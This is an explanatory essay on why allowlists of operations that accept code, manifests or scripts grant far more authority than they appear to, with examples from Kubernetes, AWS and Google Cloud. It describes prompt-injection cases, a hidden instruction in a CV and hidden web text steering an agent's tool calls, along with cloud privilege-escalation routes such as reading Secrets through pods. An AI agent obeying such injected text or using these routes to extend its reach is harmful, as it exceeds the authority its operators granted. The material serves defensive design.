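# Permitted actions that accept code, scripts or configuration as arguments

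## Allowlists, arguments and the difference between permission and authority

An allowlist specifies what a system permits, and the system refuses everything else. Companies keep allowlists of the programs that may run on their laptops and the websites that staff may open. An allowlist can also contain operations, which are named actions that a person, a program or an AI agent may request from another system, such as restarting a service, reading its logs or deploying a new version. Most operations take an argument, a value that the caller supplies with the request, such as the name of the service. For many operations, the list gives a nearly complete account of what its users can do. It no longer does when an argument can hold a script, a program or a configuration file that the receiving system will act on.

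The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an *allowlist* (older name "whitelist") as a documented list of specific elements that a policy allows. It defines a blocklist, the opposite, as a documented list of what a policy blocks. NIST also reproduces a definition from a 2015 US government glossary, which describes whitelisting as denying everything by default and allowing by exception, and calls for a clear and timely process for adding exceptions. That requirement reflects the main drawback of an allowlist, which is that legitimate work stops until someone adds the missing entry.

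Security designers have preferred allowlists since the 1960s, even though they refuse some legitimate requests, because blocklists fail in a worse way. Nobody can think of every harmful action in a large system in advance, and a blocklist permits whatever its author overlooked, while an allowlist refuses it. Wrongful refusals are also noticed sooner, because someone whose legitimate request fails will complain, probably the same day. A hole that lets harmful requests through can go unnoticed for years, because people doing ordinary work have no reason to try it.

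Refusing an action is not always safe. Massacci argues in *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle for building security* that denying access by default may no longer be enough for connected cars, planes and household devices. A deployment system can have a milder version of this problem when it refuses an urgent repair and so prolongs an outage. The case for listing what is allowed is still strong for software operations, but it only addresses which entries belong on the list. How much a single entry lets a caller do depends on what happens after the check.

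### What happens to a request to deploy

Suppose an engineer requests the operation deploy with the argument "checkout service, version 42". A gate confirms who the engineer is, finds deploy on the engineer's allowlist and passes the request to an executor, the process that carries out the operation. The executor has its own credentials and network access, often much broader than the engineer's. It exists so that the engineer can release a new version without holding credentials for the production servers.

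An interpreter behind the gate turns the argument into behaviour. An interpreter here is any component that does this, such as a shell that runs typed commands, a template engine that fills in text files, or a controller that adjusts a running system until it matches a description. Given "checkout service, version 42", the interpreter only looks up a release that the company has already built and starts it.

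The argument often carries much more than a name and a number. Kubernetes, a system for running applications across a cluster of machines, usually receives its instructions in a manifest, a file that describes the desired state of the cluster. In the example in the Kubernetes documentation, a user asks for three copies of an application. The system starts three, and if one fails, it starts a replacement without another request. The manifest also names the container image, the packaged program that each copy will run, so whoever writes the manifest decides what runs as well as how many copies.

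The operation that applies manifests is also broad because the user doesn't have to choose each change. A user can point the command-line tool at a whole directory of manifests, and the tool determines whether to create, update or delete each object. An allowlist might permit all of these changes through a single entry, apply-manifest.

An argument is code-bearing if the receiving system interprets it as a program, or if it names a program for the system to fetch and run. A manifest that contains an image name is code-bearing, but "version 42" is not, as long as the company alone decides what version 42 contains.

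Infrastructure as code applies the same practice to servers, networks and cloud services. HashiCorp's *What is Infrastructure as Code with Terraform?* defines it as managing infrastructure with configuration files instead of a graphical interface. An engineer using Terraform, HashiCorp's tool, writes files that describe the desired end state. Terraform installs the plugins it needs to communicate with each cloud platform, compares the files with its record of what already exists, previews the changes and then makes them. HashiCorp counts more than 1,000 such plugins, so one `apply` command can affect almost any service a company rents.

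These requests can also come from a CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous delivery) pipeline, which automatically builds, tests and releases software when a repository changes. *Strategies for the Integration of Software Supply Chain Security* (Chandramouli, Kautz and Torres-Arias, 2024) describes pipelines that draw code from a company's own repositories and from outside suppliers, then build, test, package and deploy it. The same pipelines handle infrastructure code and the configuration files that fix runtime settings. According to the paper, the tools driving a pipeline generally run at a higher level of trust than individual steps such as the build. A developer who may only propose changes to a file can therefore trigger programs with far more access than the developer has.

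The caller may also be an AI agent. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model and software that gives the model tools to take a range of discretionary actions, sometimes with little or no human oversight. The tools that a developer makes available work as an allowlist of operations, and the model picks which tool to call and writes the argument.

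What a model writes depends on what it has read, which makes prompt injection possible. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in content that an AI model reads, to change what it does. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score job applications. A candidate hides a line of text in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model may obey. David C attributes the weakness to how language models work. A database can keep its commands apart from the data it stores, but a language model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, including both the developer's instructions and the candidate's CV.

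Blocklists do badly here because a filter can catch a known phrase, but an attacker can reword it in endless ways. Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals are developing tools for this kind of attack on AI agents. To judge the possible damage, David C advises imagining that the attacker has direct access to the agent's tools and asking what the worst outcome would be. That depends on what those tools accept as arguments.

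### Permission and authority

The engineer in the example has no permission on the production servers, but has permission to call deploy, which changes them. *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) defines permission as what a program may do directly to an object it can access, and authority as all the effects the program can cause, directly or through other programs.

In their illustration, Alice may read the file in which Unix systems keep a list of user accounts. Bob may not, but Alice is allowed to send him messages, and she sends him copies of the text. Bob therefore has the authority to read the file but not the permission, and nobody has broken a rule. His authority comes partly from the permissions (Alice may read the file and may send messages) and partly from Alice's behaviour. If she stopped sending copies, he would lose that authority even though every permission stayed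 the same.

An audit of permissions will therefore miss people like Bob. Miller and Shapiro discuss an earlier proposal to give security officers a list of everyone with access to a compromised object. If someone has access through an intermediary, the list includes the intermediary but not that person.

An analyst who knows only the permissions has to assume that every program along the way will do anything it is permitted to do, so the resulting limit on authority is safe but very loose. Knowing how some of the programs behave allows a tighter limit. In Miller and Shapiro's example, Alice places a small program between Bob and a third party, Carol. The program forwards Bob's requests to Carol until Alice switches it off. Judged by its permissions alone, it might one day give Bob unrestricted access to Carol, but an analyst who reads its code can see that it never will.

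The executor behind an allowlist is an intermediary of this sort. It has broad access but offers the engineers who can call it only a few fixed behaviours. An allowlist of operations limits authority to the extent that those behaviours really are fixed. The old advice is to give each program the least privilege it needs, which Miller and Shapiro find ambiguous because "privilege" could mean either permission or authority. An engineer with one permitted operation has very little permission but could have any amount of authority.

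The form of an argument affects how much authority its recipient needs. Miller and Shapiro show this with two Unix commands that copy a file. In the first, the user runs the program cp with the names of the original and the copy. The program receives these names as text and has to look up the files itself, as the user would. Since the user might have typed any names, cp needs all of the user's authority over the file system, even to copy a single file.

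The other command uses cat, a program that copies its input to its output. The shell, the program that reads what the user types, opens both files beforehand and passes them to cat already open. The result on disk is the same, but cat never receives a file name to look up, so the two open files are all the authority it needs. On ordinary systems, cat still runs with all of its user's authority. Miller and Shapiro argue that a system could remove the excess authority and the copy would still succeed, whereas cp would stop working. They extend the idea to arguments that are themselves code, with a loader that starts a program with only the references its caller supplies.

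### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

A program that has to look up names can do harm without containing an error. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy illustrates this with what he calls a nearly true story from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features people used and wrote them to a file in its own directory. To allow this, Tymshare's staff gave it a licence to write to any file in that directory.

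The same directory held the company's billing records. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which confirmed that the compiler had its licence and allowed the write. This destroyed the billing information.

Hardy considers the obvious repairs and finds a problem with each. The compiler could refuse to write output to other people's directories, but users have good reasons to send it there. It could refuse to write output to its own directory, but some users may have legitimate access to it, and the directory did not yet have a name when the programmers wrote this part of the compiler. Checking for the billing file by name would protect only one of several sensitive files, and someone would have to extend the check for each new one. The last two checks are blocklists,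 which protect only what is listed. Hardy also observes that the code was correct when the programmers wrote it and became wrong later, when someone else granted the licence.

Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority. It had the user's authority for the debugging output and its own licence for the statistics, but it could not indicate which one it was using for a given write. A privileged program that misuses its own privileges because of its caller's input is therefore called a confused deputy. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred the arrangement that cat uses. The user passes the program a reference that both identifies the output file and carries the right to write to it. A user with no right to write to the billing file has no such reference to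 pass, so the attack fails without any check on file names.

David C applies the term "confused deputy" to AI, and suggests treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A conventional confused deputy can be remedied in the way Hardy described, but David C doubts that a language model can be, and recommends fixed safeguards outside the model to limit what the system can do.

### Naming a target and supplying a program

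Hardy's concept of the confused deputy is a poor fit for the misuse of privileged executors that accept code as an argument. In Hardy's example, the Tymshare compiler ran only Tymshare's code. The user supplied a file name, and the damage came from combining that target with the compiler's write access. When the operation is run-job and the argument is a script, the caller also supplies the behaviour. The executor need not be confused about anything, since running the script is its job.

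The two cases also differ in what a check would have to establish. For the compiler, it had to establish whether this user may write to this file, and Hardy's remedy settles that before the compiler starts. A script has no single target to look up, because it can choose its targets while it runs, and no general method can determine everything an arbitrary program will do from its text. The executor's fixed behaviour also no longer keeps the caller's authority within a tight limit, because the argument now supplies the behaviour. The analyst is left with the loose limit, called the executor's reach, which is everything that the executor's credentials, files and network connections would let a program do.

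Hardy mentions a closer parallel in a parenthesis, which he calls the companion problem. Anyone who starts a program gives it their authority, and a Trojan horse, a harmful program disguised as a useful one, exploits this. An executor that accepts code as an argument is in the same position as the person who starts the Trojan horse. It runs a program that someone else wrote, and that program gets the executor's credentials unless an engineer has arranged for it to run with fewer privileges.

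A single attack can involve both problems. Hidden text on a web page might lead an AI agent to restart a service that the attacker chose, as in Hardy's story but with a model in place of the compiler. Checking whether the agent's user may restart that service would stop the attack. But if the agent can also call run-job, the hidden text can dictate a script, and the same kind of check would allow it because it examines only the job's name.

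## How one argument can undo a short list of permitted operations

The length of an allowlist is a poor guide to what its users can do. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven AI coding agents, found that the agents gave their models anywhere from one tool to more than 109. The single tool was a shell, which runs any command the model writes, so the agent with the shortest list may have more authority than agents with dozens of narrow tools. Comparing two lists requires checking what the executor does with each argument.

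### Five kinds of argument

An identifier from a fixed set gives the caller the least freedom. To restart a service, the caller supplies one of, say, 20 service names, and the executor looks it up in a table that the company maintains. If the name is in the table, the executor runs the restart code that the operation's author wrote. Otherwise it refuses the request.

Structured data includes numbers, dates and records with named fields. The executor parses it and passes the values to the author's code. Asking for ten copies of a service instead of two has a bigger effect, but the same kind of effect. The value can still matter a great deal, as when someone adds an extra zero to a payment. A record can also contain more powerful arguments. For example, a Kubernetes manifest has the form of structured data, but one of its fields names the container image to run, so a reviewer has to judge the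 manifest by that field.

A template is text with gaps to fill in, and an expression is a formula to work out, such as today's date minus 30 days. The executor passes either one to an evaluator and uses the result. The evaluator's functions determine what a template or expression can do. An evaluator limited to arithmetic and text handling can only produce a value, but if it can also read files or start other software, the template is effectively a program. The result may also need its own check, because templates often produce manifests and scripts.

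When the argument is a program, the executor starts an interpreter, and the program determines every step after that, including steps that depend on what it finds as it runs. Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026) write in *Authority Is Not a String* that a coding agent's unrestricted command can reach the network, read secrets, rewrite a project's version history or install packages with the user's privileges.

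The argument may also refer to a program stored elsewhere, such as by giving the tag of a container image or the address of a Terraform module (a reusable package of infrastructure code). The executor fetches and runs whatever it finds there. Such a reference can look exactly like an identifier such as "version 42", but they differ in who controls the content behind them. If the caller can change that content, the caller has supplied a program and can change it after someone has checked it.

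Code that a command loads from files is easy to overlook. Bouras and colleagues give the example of pytest, a common tool for running a project's tests. A gate might reasonably allow pytest by name, but pytest loads the project's own files as it runs. Anyone who can edit those files and call pytest can therefore run code of their choice.

### Counting calls and counting effects

A hypothetical company has 20 services and 50 approved builds, and any build can run as any service. Its allowlist starts with three operations, and someone then adds a fourth.

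| Operation | Accepted arguments | Possible calls |
|---|---|---|
| restart | one of 20 services | 20 |
| scale | one of 20 services, 1 to 10 copies | 200 |
| deploy | one of 20 services, one of 50 approved builds | 1,000 |
| apply | a manifest of 10,000 bytes | about 10^24,082 |

The first three operations allow 1,220 calls, which an engineer could read in an afternoon. The last figure comes from the number of possible 10,000-byte strings, which is 256^10,000 because each byte has 256 possible values.

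The large number of possible strings is not itself the problem. The executor would reject almost all of them as gibberish. An operation that adds a 10,000-byte note to a log accepts just as many strings, but each can only add a note, provided nothing later interprets the log.

Even the 1,220 calls lead to more outcomes than anyone could test. Each service can run any of 50 builds in 1 to 10 copies, which makes 500 settings per service and about 10^54 combinations for all 20. This is not a serious problem, because every combination consists of approved builds running in permitted numbers. That stops being true once the list includes apply, because a manifest can name an image that nobody at the company has approved. A single such manifest, if accepted, can run code that copies the customer database, provided the code has the necessary credentials and network access.

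### The authority of an operation

Miller and Shapiro's definition of authority extends naturally from a program to a single operation. Let A be the set of arguments that the gate accepts. Let effects(a, c, e) be everything that could happen when the executor interprets the argument a with credentials c in environment e, where the environment means the files, network connections and other systems around the executor. The authority of the operation is the union of these effects over all accepted arguments:

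authority = ⋃ effects(a, c, e), for every a in A

An effect belongs to the union if at least one accepted argument can cause it, however unlikely anyone is to send that argument.

The definition includes the credentials and the environment because a caller's authority can grow while the allowlist stays the same. Alan Karp notes in Nicol's *Permity* (2026), a mailing-list discussion of permission and authority, that a caller's authority changes whenever the object it invokes changes its behaviour. Giving the executor a new credential can also change the caller's authority, much as Tymshare's staff put the billing file at risk by giving their compiler a licence.

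Now let A contain every program in a general-purpose language. Some program can cause any given effect within the executor's reach, so the union contains all of those effects and no others. The operation's authority is therefore almost equal to the reach, minus whatever time limits, size limits or missing software rule out. People sometimes call such an operation "unbounded", which is accurate only in the sense that the reach is its one remaining bound. An arbitrary script can do very little on an executor with no credentials, no network connection and an empty directory.

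An allowlist grants at least the combined authority of its entries, so one very broad entry can make the others irrelevant. If a list permits restart, scale, deploy and apply, and apply runs on an executor that can restart, scale and deploy services, removing the other three operations would not reduce what the list's users can do.

*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in real coding agents. The researchers listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project or reading a file of credentials, and determined which of them each agent could bring about in each of its modes. OpenCode's planning mode blocks its main agent's ordinary file-editing tool but keeps the shell, and the agent could bring about the same 537 outcomes in planning mode as in normal mode. The planning mode of Gemini CLI, Google's agent, removes the shell, and the count fell from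 552 in normal mode to 76. The totals depend on which outcomes the researchers chose, and they are lower bounds because the researchers may have missed some routes to those outcomes, though it would take many missed routes to close the gap between 76 and 552.

Despite such results, people keep the shell because it works better. In *Is Bash All You Need?*, Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026) gave two AI models, Opus-4.8 and GPT-5.5, office tasks with either a shell or a catalogue of purpose-built tools. On tasks from a simulated software company, the models scored 21.8 to 24.5 percentage points higher with the shell than with a catalogue of 60 tools. On tasks from banking, consulting and law, they scored 4.8 to 7.4 points higher with the shell than with a catalogue of 20. With the shell, they also used 19 to 72% fewer tokens, the units of text that models process and customers pay for. The researchers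 built the 60-tool catalogue themselves, and a better one might have narrowed the gap. Still, a team that replaces a shell with a list of narrow operations should expect some loss of performance and efficiency.

### What a checker can establish about a program

The gate cannot perfectly screen out dangerous programs by reading each one before accepting it. Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation that if some programs have a property and others lack it, and the property concerns what programs do when they run, no algorithm can always decide correctly whether a given program has it. Rice's theorem does not apply to properties of the text itself, so a checker can easily establish that a script is under 100 lines long or never contains the word "billing".

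If a checker could always tell whether a script will delete the billing file, it could also tell whether any calculation that touches no files ever finishes. We could write a script that performs the calculation and then deletes the billing file, and the checker would tell us whether the script ever reaches the deletion. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine whether a calculation finishes in every case, so the checker cannot exist. Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, in *Program Analysis Is Harder Than Verification*, prove a version of the theorem both for tools that look for true statements about a program and for tools that check a statement supplied to them.

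Rice's theorem rules out a checker that is right about every program, but it allows one that makes only harmless mistakes. *Static Analysis*, a set of lecture slides from Aarhus University, gives the example of a tool that answers either "definitely" or "not really sure" when asked whether a program always finishes. A gate can use such a tool safely by treating "not really sure" as a refusal. A checker that refuses whatever it cannot show to be safe is called conservative.

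A conservative checker also refuses some safe programs. In *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider (2006) consider the rule that a program must eventually finish. A checker can enforce this rule by accepting only programs that finish within 100 steps, but it then refuses a harmless program that needs 101. Such a checker is in effect an allowlist for behaviour. Scanning scripts for commands known to be dangerous is a blocklist, and it misses dangerous commands that aren't on the list.

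A monitor can also enforce a rule by watching a program as it runs, instead of predicting what it will do. Hamlen and colleagues take the rule that a program must never write to the boot sector, the part of a disk that a computer reads first when it starts. No check in advance can decide for every program whether it will obey this rule, but a monitor can intercept each write and halt the program just before a forbidden one. Monitoring usually slows the program, and it may reveal a violation only after the program has done part of its work, which someone may then have to undo.

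### A reliable "no" and a "maybe"

Miller and Shapiro describe the same asymmetry in the analysis of permissions. One cannot generally predict whether a program will ever gain access to an object, but a conservative analysis can either reliably rule out access or leave it as a possibility. When an executor runs scripts, a script might alter anything the executor can reach. But if the executor cannot reach the billing database, directly or through another system, then no script it runs can alter that database, and nobody has to read the scripts to be sure of this.

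People sometimes take a famous result by Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) to mean that nobody can ever work out what an access-control system allows. *Protection in Operating Systems* models such a system as a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each object. The cells contain rights, such as the right to read a file. A fixed set of commands can change the table. Each command checks for certain rights and, if they are present, adds or deletes rights or creates or destroys rows and columns. The question is whether some sequence of commands could ever put a given right into a cell that lacked it.

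Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can determine, for every system of that type, whether a right can leak. They showed that the table can imitate a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. Rows stand for the cells of the machine's tape, rights stand for the symbols written there, and a particular right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state. An algorithm that could always predict leaks could therefore predict whether any Turing machine reaches its final state, which no algorithm can do.

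According to Miller and Shapiro, people often misread this as saying that the question is never decidable. What the result does establish is that designing a set of rules with an undecidable question is possible and even "depressingly easy". They cite three protection systems for which researchers have shown that the question can be decided. The 1976 paper was itself careful on this point. It did not rule out a proof of safety for a particular system, and it gave an algorithm for systems in which each command makes only one change to the table. (Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found and corrected an error in its account of how hard the question is for those systems.)

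Harrison and colleagues thought such one-change systems too simple to be realistic. But O'Reilly's textbook chapter *Foundational Results* recounts that, in the same year, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system whose security an algorithm can decide in time proportional to the system's size. If no command can create anything new, an algorithm can also decide in principle whether a system is secure, but Harrison and colleagues showed that the work probably grows exponentially with the size of the table.

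They also drew a comparison with programming languages. A grammar is ambiguous if some text has two readings under its rules, and no algorithm can detect this for every grammar. A conservative test called LR(k) proves many grammars unambiguous and leaves the rest undecided. Most programming languages have grammars that pass it. A company could similarly ask callers to write scripts in a form that its checker can handle. Whether callers would tolerate this depends on how much ordinary work fits the form.

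### Who chooses the side effects

One could object that operations that accept code are not a special case, because every useful operation has side effects. Restarting the checkout service interrupts customers halfway through a purchase. Deploying an approved build runs a lot of code, some of which surely contains mistakes.

This is true, but restart's author chose its side effects, and they are much the same for every caller. The author can test, document and correct them once for everybody. With run-job, the caller chooses the effects in each request, and run-job's author may never learn what they were.

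Miller and Shapiro give a general reason why an author's choices can limit a caller. Any component that keeps its internal data private gives its callers only restricted authority over that data, because every change has to go through the component's own code. They apply this to a military security problem in which a program cleared for secret material may send information to one cleared for top secret material but may not receive any back. Their solution is a small component that the first program can only write to and the second can only read from.

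Boebert had argued earlier that systems of this kind could not enforce the rule, because the lower program could send a reference to an object instead of plain data, and the two programs could use it to open a channel in the other direction. Miller and Shapiro's component accepts only whole numbers, which carry information but give no access to anything, so the attack fails. The protection depends largely on the type of argument the component accepts.

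Such a limit is only as good as the code that implements it. If the restart operation pastes the service name into a shell command without checking it, a caller may be able to run other commands by including them in the name. Build approval can fail in a similar way. If the engineer who calls deploy can also get any build approved without review, that engineer again controls what deploy does.

### Four places to set a limit

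Authority can be reduced at each part of its definition. The most direct way is for the gate to accept fewer strings as the argument. Bouras and colleagues define a coding agent's permission as a type of effect together with a test that the arguments must pass. For example, a permission might allow writing a file only within a certain directory. The test has to check the property that matters. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) points out that a type check on an argument can reject a malformed account number but cannot establish that a well-formed one belongs to the right recipient.

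A limit can also depend on where the value came from. The gate might accept a build number from the company's release system and refuse the same number if an AI agent copied it from a web page. *ToolFence* (2026) uses such limits against attacks in which the agent calls a permitted tool but the attacker has changed an important argument, such as the recipient of a payment.

Designers can also restrict the language of the argument, since an interpreter can be built to offer only certain effects. Mak and colleagues tested an arrangement in which the model writes a program, with loops and intermediate results, that can act only by calling functions from the approved catalogue. The program can then do whatever those functions can do in combination. This arrangement scored below the shell on both sets of tasks, and they recommend it mainly where security or compliance rules require a fixed catalogue.

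The last place is the executor's reach, which engineers can limit by removing credentials, files and network connections without understanding the argument. Chen and colleagues distinguish between checking a request and putting a boundary around whatever it sets in motion. In the agents they studied, a gap in the checks let the agent act without a reviewer only where no such boundary applied. Bouras and colleagues, whose method checks arguments, still call for a sandbox around the commands it allows.

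## Starting a workload in a cluster or cloud, and the identity it runs under

Removing an executor's credentials limits its reach only if the caller cannot choose others, and in Kubernetes the caller often can. Programs in a cluster act under service accounts, which are identities for software instead of people, each with its own permissions. A manifest can name the service account as well as the image. An engineer who is allowed to create one type of object in one part of a cluster can therefore gain the permissions of every service account in that part.

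### From a manifest to a running container

A pod is the smallest unit that Kubernetes runs, and it holds one or more containers. When an engineer applies a manifest for a pod, the command-line tool sends the object to the API server, which handles requests to read or change the cluster's objects. The Kubernetes documentation divides the server's handling of the request into authentication, authorization, admission control and storage.

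Authentication establishes who is making a request. The server typically gets a username, and sometimes a list of groups, from a certificate or token. Kubernetes stores no user records for people, so the later steps rely on this information alone.

Authorization determines whether that user may make this type of request. Many clusters use role-based access control (RBAC) for this. Google Cloud's *Best practices for GKE RBAC* explains that each rule in a role combines types of object with verbs such as get, create and delete. An administrator binds the role to a user across the whole cluster or within a namespace, which is a named division of the cluster. RBAC is a pure allowlist, because its rules can only allow requests.

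Admission control is the first step that can act on the manifest's contents. Admission controllers are modules that can change or reject the object, and a single rejection ends the request. Some controllers fill in missing values. For example, if the manifest names no service account, the pod gets the one called "default", which exists in every namespace. The server then validates and stores the object.

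The stored pod does not run until a scheduler picks a machine (a "node") for it. The kubelet, an agent on that machine, then has the image fetched and the container started. By default, the pod receives a token for its service account. The program in the container can use the token to send requests to the API server, which applies the service account's permissions to them, not the engineer's.

Engineers often create pods indirectly. A Deployment specifies how many copies of an application to run, and a Job specifies a program to run until it finishes. Controllers watch for these objects and use their own permissions to create the pods. Someone who may create Jobs but not pods can therefore still cause pods to be created, which is authority without permission in Miller and Shapiro's sense.

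### What the authorization step can see

Kubernetes' *Authorization* lists every detail of a request that this step considers. The main ones are the user, the user's groups, the verb, the type of object, its namespace and, for some verbs, its name. For the engineer's pod, this step checks whether the user may create pods in this namespace. It does not consider the image, the command, the passwords and files to attach, or the choice of service account.

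RBAC applies the same permission to every request a caller makes to create a pod in a given namespace, whatever the manifest contains. One manifest might start a container that prints the date and exits, while another might run an image that nobody at the company has seen, attach the production database password and use the most powerful service account in the namespace. An RBAC rule can limit updates to one named object, but Google Cloud points out that it cannot limit creation by name.

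This design is deliberate, and *KEP-5681* (Käldström, 2025), a proposal to extend Kubernetes authorization, gives several reasons for it. Some requests contain no object to examine. Decoding the contents of a request that the server will refuse anyway wastes processing time and memory, and an attacker could use this to overload the server. Admission controllers may also change the object later, so an early check could approve a version that the server never stores. Checking only general details, such as verbs and object types, also lets a company use one access-control system for Kubernetes and its other services.

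An administrator who wants to allow only some pods has to grant too much during authorization and take part of it back during admission. Käldström notes that the admission rule has to be active before the permission is granted. This arrangement can also mislead users, because the Kubernetes command that checks whether a user may do something covers only authorization. It can return "yes" for a request that an admission rule then rejects.

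Käldström proposes letting the authorization step approve a request conditionally. For example, a user could be allowed to create storage volumes only if the storage class is "dev", and the server would check that condition during admission. The server would still reject a user with no relevant permission before decoding the object. Käldström planned an experimental version for Kubernetes 1.37, but the August 2026 Kubernetes list of experimental features in that release does not include it.

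### Access that comes with creating a workload

According to Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices*, permission to create workloads in a namespace implicitly grants access to many other resources in it, including Secrets (passwords and keys), ConfigMaps (ordinary settings) and volumes (stored files). It also grants the API access of any service account in the namespace, because a pod can run as any of them.

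Reading Secrets normally requires its own permission, which an administrator may have deliberately withheld from an engineer. But if the engineer can create pods, they can have a pod mount a Secret, and the program in the pod can then read it. Like Bob in Miller and Shapiro's example, the engineer would not appear in an audit of who may read Secrets.

Some secrets hold the token of a more powerful service account, so they can also give the engineer further access. On volumes, the engineer may be able to change the files that another workload depends on, as well as read them.

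The same warning applies to any object that causes pods to be created, including types a company has added. Kubernetes lets administrators define new types of object and run controllers that act on them. For example, a company might add a type called Report, whose controller starts a pod using an image and a service account that the user chooses. Permission to create Reports is then roughly equivalent to permission to create pods, although its name doesn't suggest this.

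Two common precautions do little to restrict someone who can create pods. The first, which Google Cloud recommends, is to give each workload its own service account with only the permissions it needs. This limits the damage from a break-in, because an attacker who takes over one workload gets only that workload's permissions, but someone who can create pods can choose any service account in the namespace. The second is to configure a service account so that pods do not receive its token automatically. The pod's own setting takes precedence, so whoever writes the manifest can turn the token back on.

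A pod's configuration can also request special privileges on its machine, and the Kubernetes project warns that users who can run such pods may gain control of the machine and possibly more. Administrators can block these pods with the Pod Security Standards, which are predefined admission rules, but the standards do not limit which service account a pod uses.

The project concludes that "boundaries within a namespace should be considered weak". It still recommends giving each user as few permissions as possible, but tells administrators to use separate namespaces for resources that need different levels of trust.

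### A "get" permission that can run commands

RBAC's verbs can also be misleading. The kubelet on each machine has its own interface, separate from the API server. This interface provides status information and can also run commands inside containers. The `nodes/proxy` permission covers all of the interface's functions that have no narrower permission. Administrators have routinely given monitoring tools the verb "get" on `nodes/proxy`, which looks like read-only access.

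In January 2026, the Kubernetes project strengthened its warning that this permission is not read-only. Kubernetes' *Kubelet authentication/authorization* explains why. The kubelet takes the verb from the request's HTTP method, so a GET request, normally used for reading, counts as "get". Some kubelet functions also accept WebSocket connections, which carry data in both directions but begin with a GET request. The "get" permission therefore authorizes running commands in any container on the machine, and commands sent this way bypass admission control and the API server's audit log.

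The verb accurately described the form of the request but not its effect, which the administrator needed to know. Kubernetes (2026) announced in April 2026 that narrower permissions were generally available in version 1.36, so a tool can list a machine's pods or check its health without `nodes/proxy`. The broad permission still works, to avoid breaking existing tools, so a monitoring tool that already has it keeps its excess authority until someone changes its role. At the time of the announcement, dozens of widely used installation packages still granted `nodes/proxy` by default.

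### Choosing an identity in AWS and Google Cloud

Cloud providers also run customers' code under identities that the customers choose. In Amazon Web Services (AWS), this identity is a role with a set of permissions. A customer who sets up an application on a virtual machine can pass a role to the service that runs the machine, and the application then receives temporary credentials for that role.

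AWS illustrates the risk with a user called Alice who is not allowed to use S3, its file storage service. If Alice could pass a role with S3 access to a service that runs jobs, that service could work with the files on her behalf.

AWS prevents this with a permission called PassRole. Alice includes the role as a parameter in a request, such as one to create a function or start a virtual machine, and the service checks whether she may pass that role. She needs one permission for the operation and another for the role. An administrator can limit the second to approved roles and particular services. In most cases, AWS advises against replacing the list of roles with a wildcard, because the user could then pass any role.

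In terms of the earlier definition of authority, a Kubernetes user chooses the credentials *c* as part of the argument *a*, and authorization examines neither. PassRole restricts *c* to a separate allowlist, so the code may still be arbitrary, but it can only run with approved credentials. If an approved role has very broad permissions, the caller still gets very broad authority.

For most services, the customer passes the role only once, during setup, and the service can use it from then on. Anyone who can later replace the code that the service runs gets the role's permissions without passing the role themselves. Administrators therefore have to control who can change the code as well as who can attach the role.

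CloudTrail, the AWS activity log, contains no PassRole entries because PassRole is a permission, not a request. To find out who attached a role to a function, an investigator has to look up the request that created the function.

Google Cloud calls these identities service accounts, as Kubernetes does. According to Google Cloud's *Roles for service account authentication*, a user needs two permissions to create a virtual machine and attach a service account to it: permission to create the machine and `iam.serviceAccounts.actAs`. The Service Account User role includes `iam.serviceAccounts.actAs`. An administrator can grant that role for one service account or for a whole project, which covers every service account in it.

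The Service Account User role does not let its holder create credentials for the account directly, which requires a different role. But code running on the virtual machine can obtain the account's credentials, so a user who controls that code can use it to do whatever the service account may do, even without the other role.

Some of Google's services used to lack the second check. Google Cloud reports that users of its managed version of Airflow, a tool for scheduling data-processing jobs, could attach any service account in their project, even without permission to use any of them. Users of App Engine, which hosts web applications, could deploy code under a default account that automatically received the broad Editor role. Google acknowledges that these users might have gained "elevated, non-obvious permissions". It now requires the check, but the old behaviour remains in place for some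 organizations that depended on it, and they need to disable it themselves.

Kubernetes RBAC still works like those older services. A user who may create pods in a namespace needs no further permission to choose the pods' service account, unless an administrator adds an admission rule.

### Three service accounts and one permission

In this example, a namespace called shop has three service accounts besides its default account, which has no useful permissions. The account *viewer* can list the pods in shop, *releaser* can create and change Deployments there, and *installer* can change any object in the cluster. An engineer's only permission is to create Jobs in shop, so she can't read Secrets, change Deployments or even list the Jobs she has created. No admission rule restricts what a Job contains.

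Each Job runs under one account, but the engineer can submit as many Jobs as she likes. The changes she can make through the API server are therefore the combined effects of all three accounts:

effects(viewer) ∪ effects(releaser) ∪ effects(installer) = effects(installer)

The *installer* account can do everything the other accounts can, so the union of their permissions is the same as *installer*'s. The engineer's one permission gives her control of the whole cluster.

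Even if a rule stopped Jobs from using *installer*, the engineer could still run a Job as *releaser*, which is allowed to create Deployments, and the pods of a Deployment can run as *installer*. Working out her authority means listing the accounts she can use, adding the accounts those accounts can use, and repeating the second step until the list stops growing.

Now suppose the administrator moves each account into its own namespace. All three accounts can keep their permissions, because an administrator can grant an account permissions in other namespaces. But a pod can only use service accounts from its own namespace, so the accounts the engineer can use now depend on where she may create Jobs.

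| Where the engineer may create Jobs | Accounts her Jobs can use | What they can do through the API server |
|---|---|---|
| shop, while it holds all three accounts | viewer, releaser, installer | change anything in the cluster |
| viewer's own namespace | viewer | list the pods in shop |
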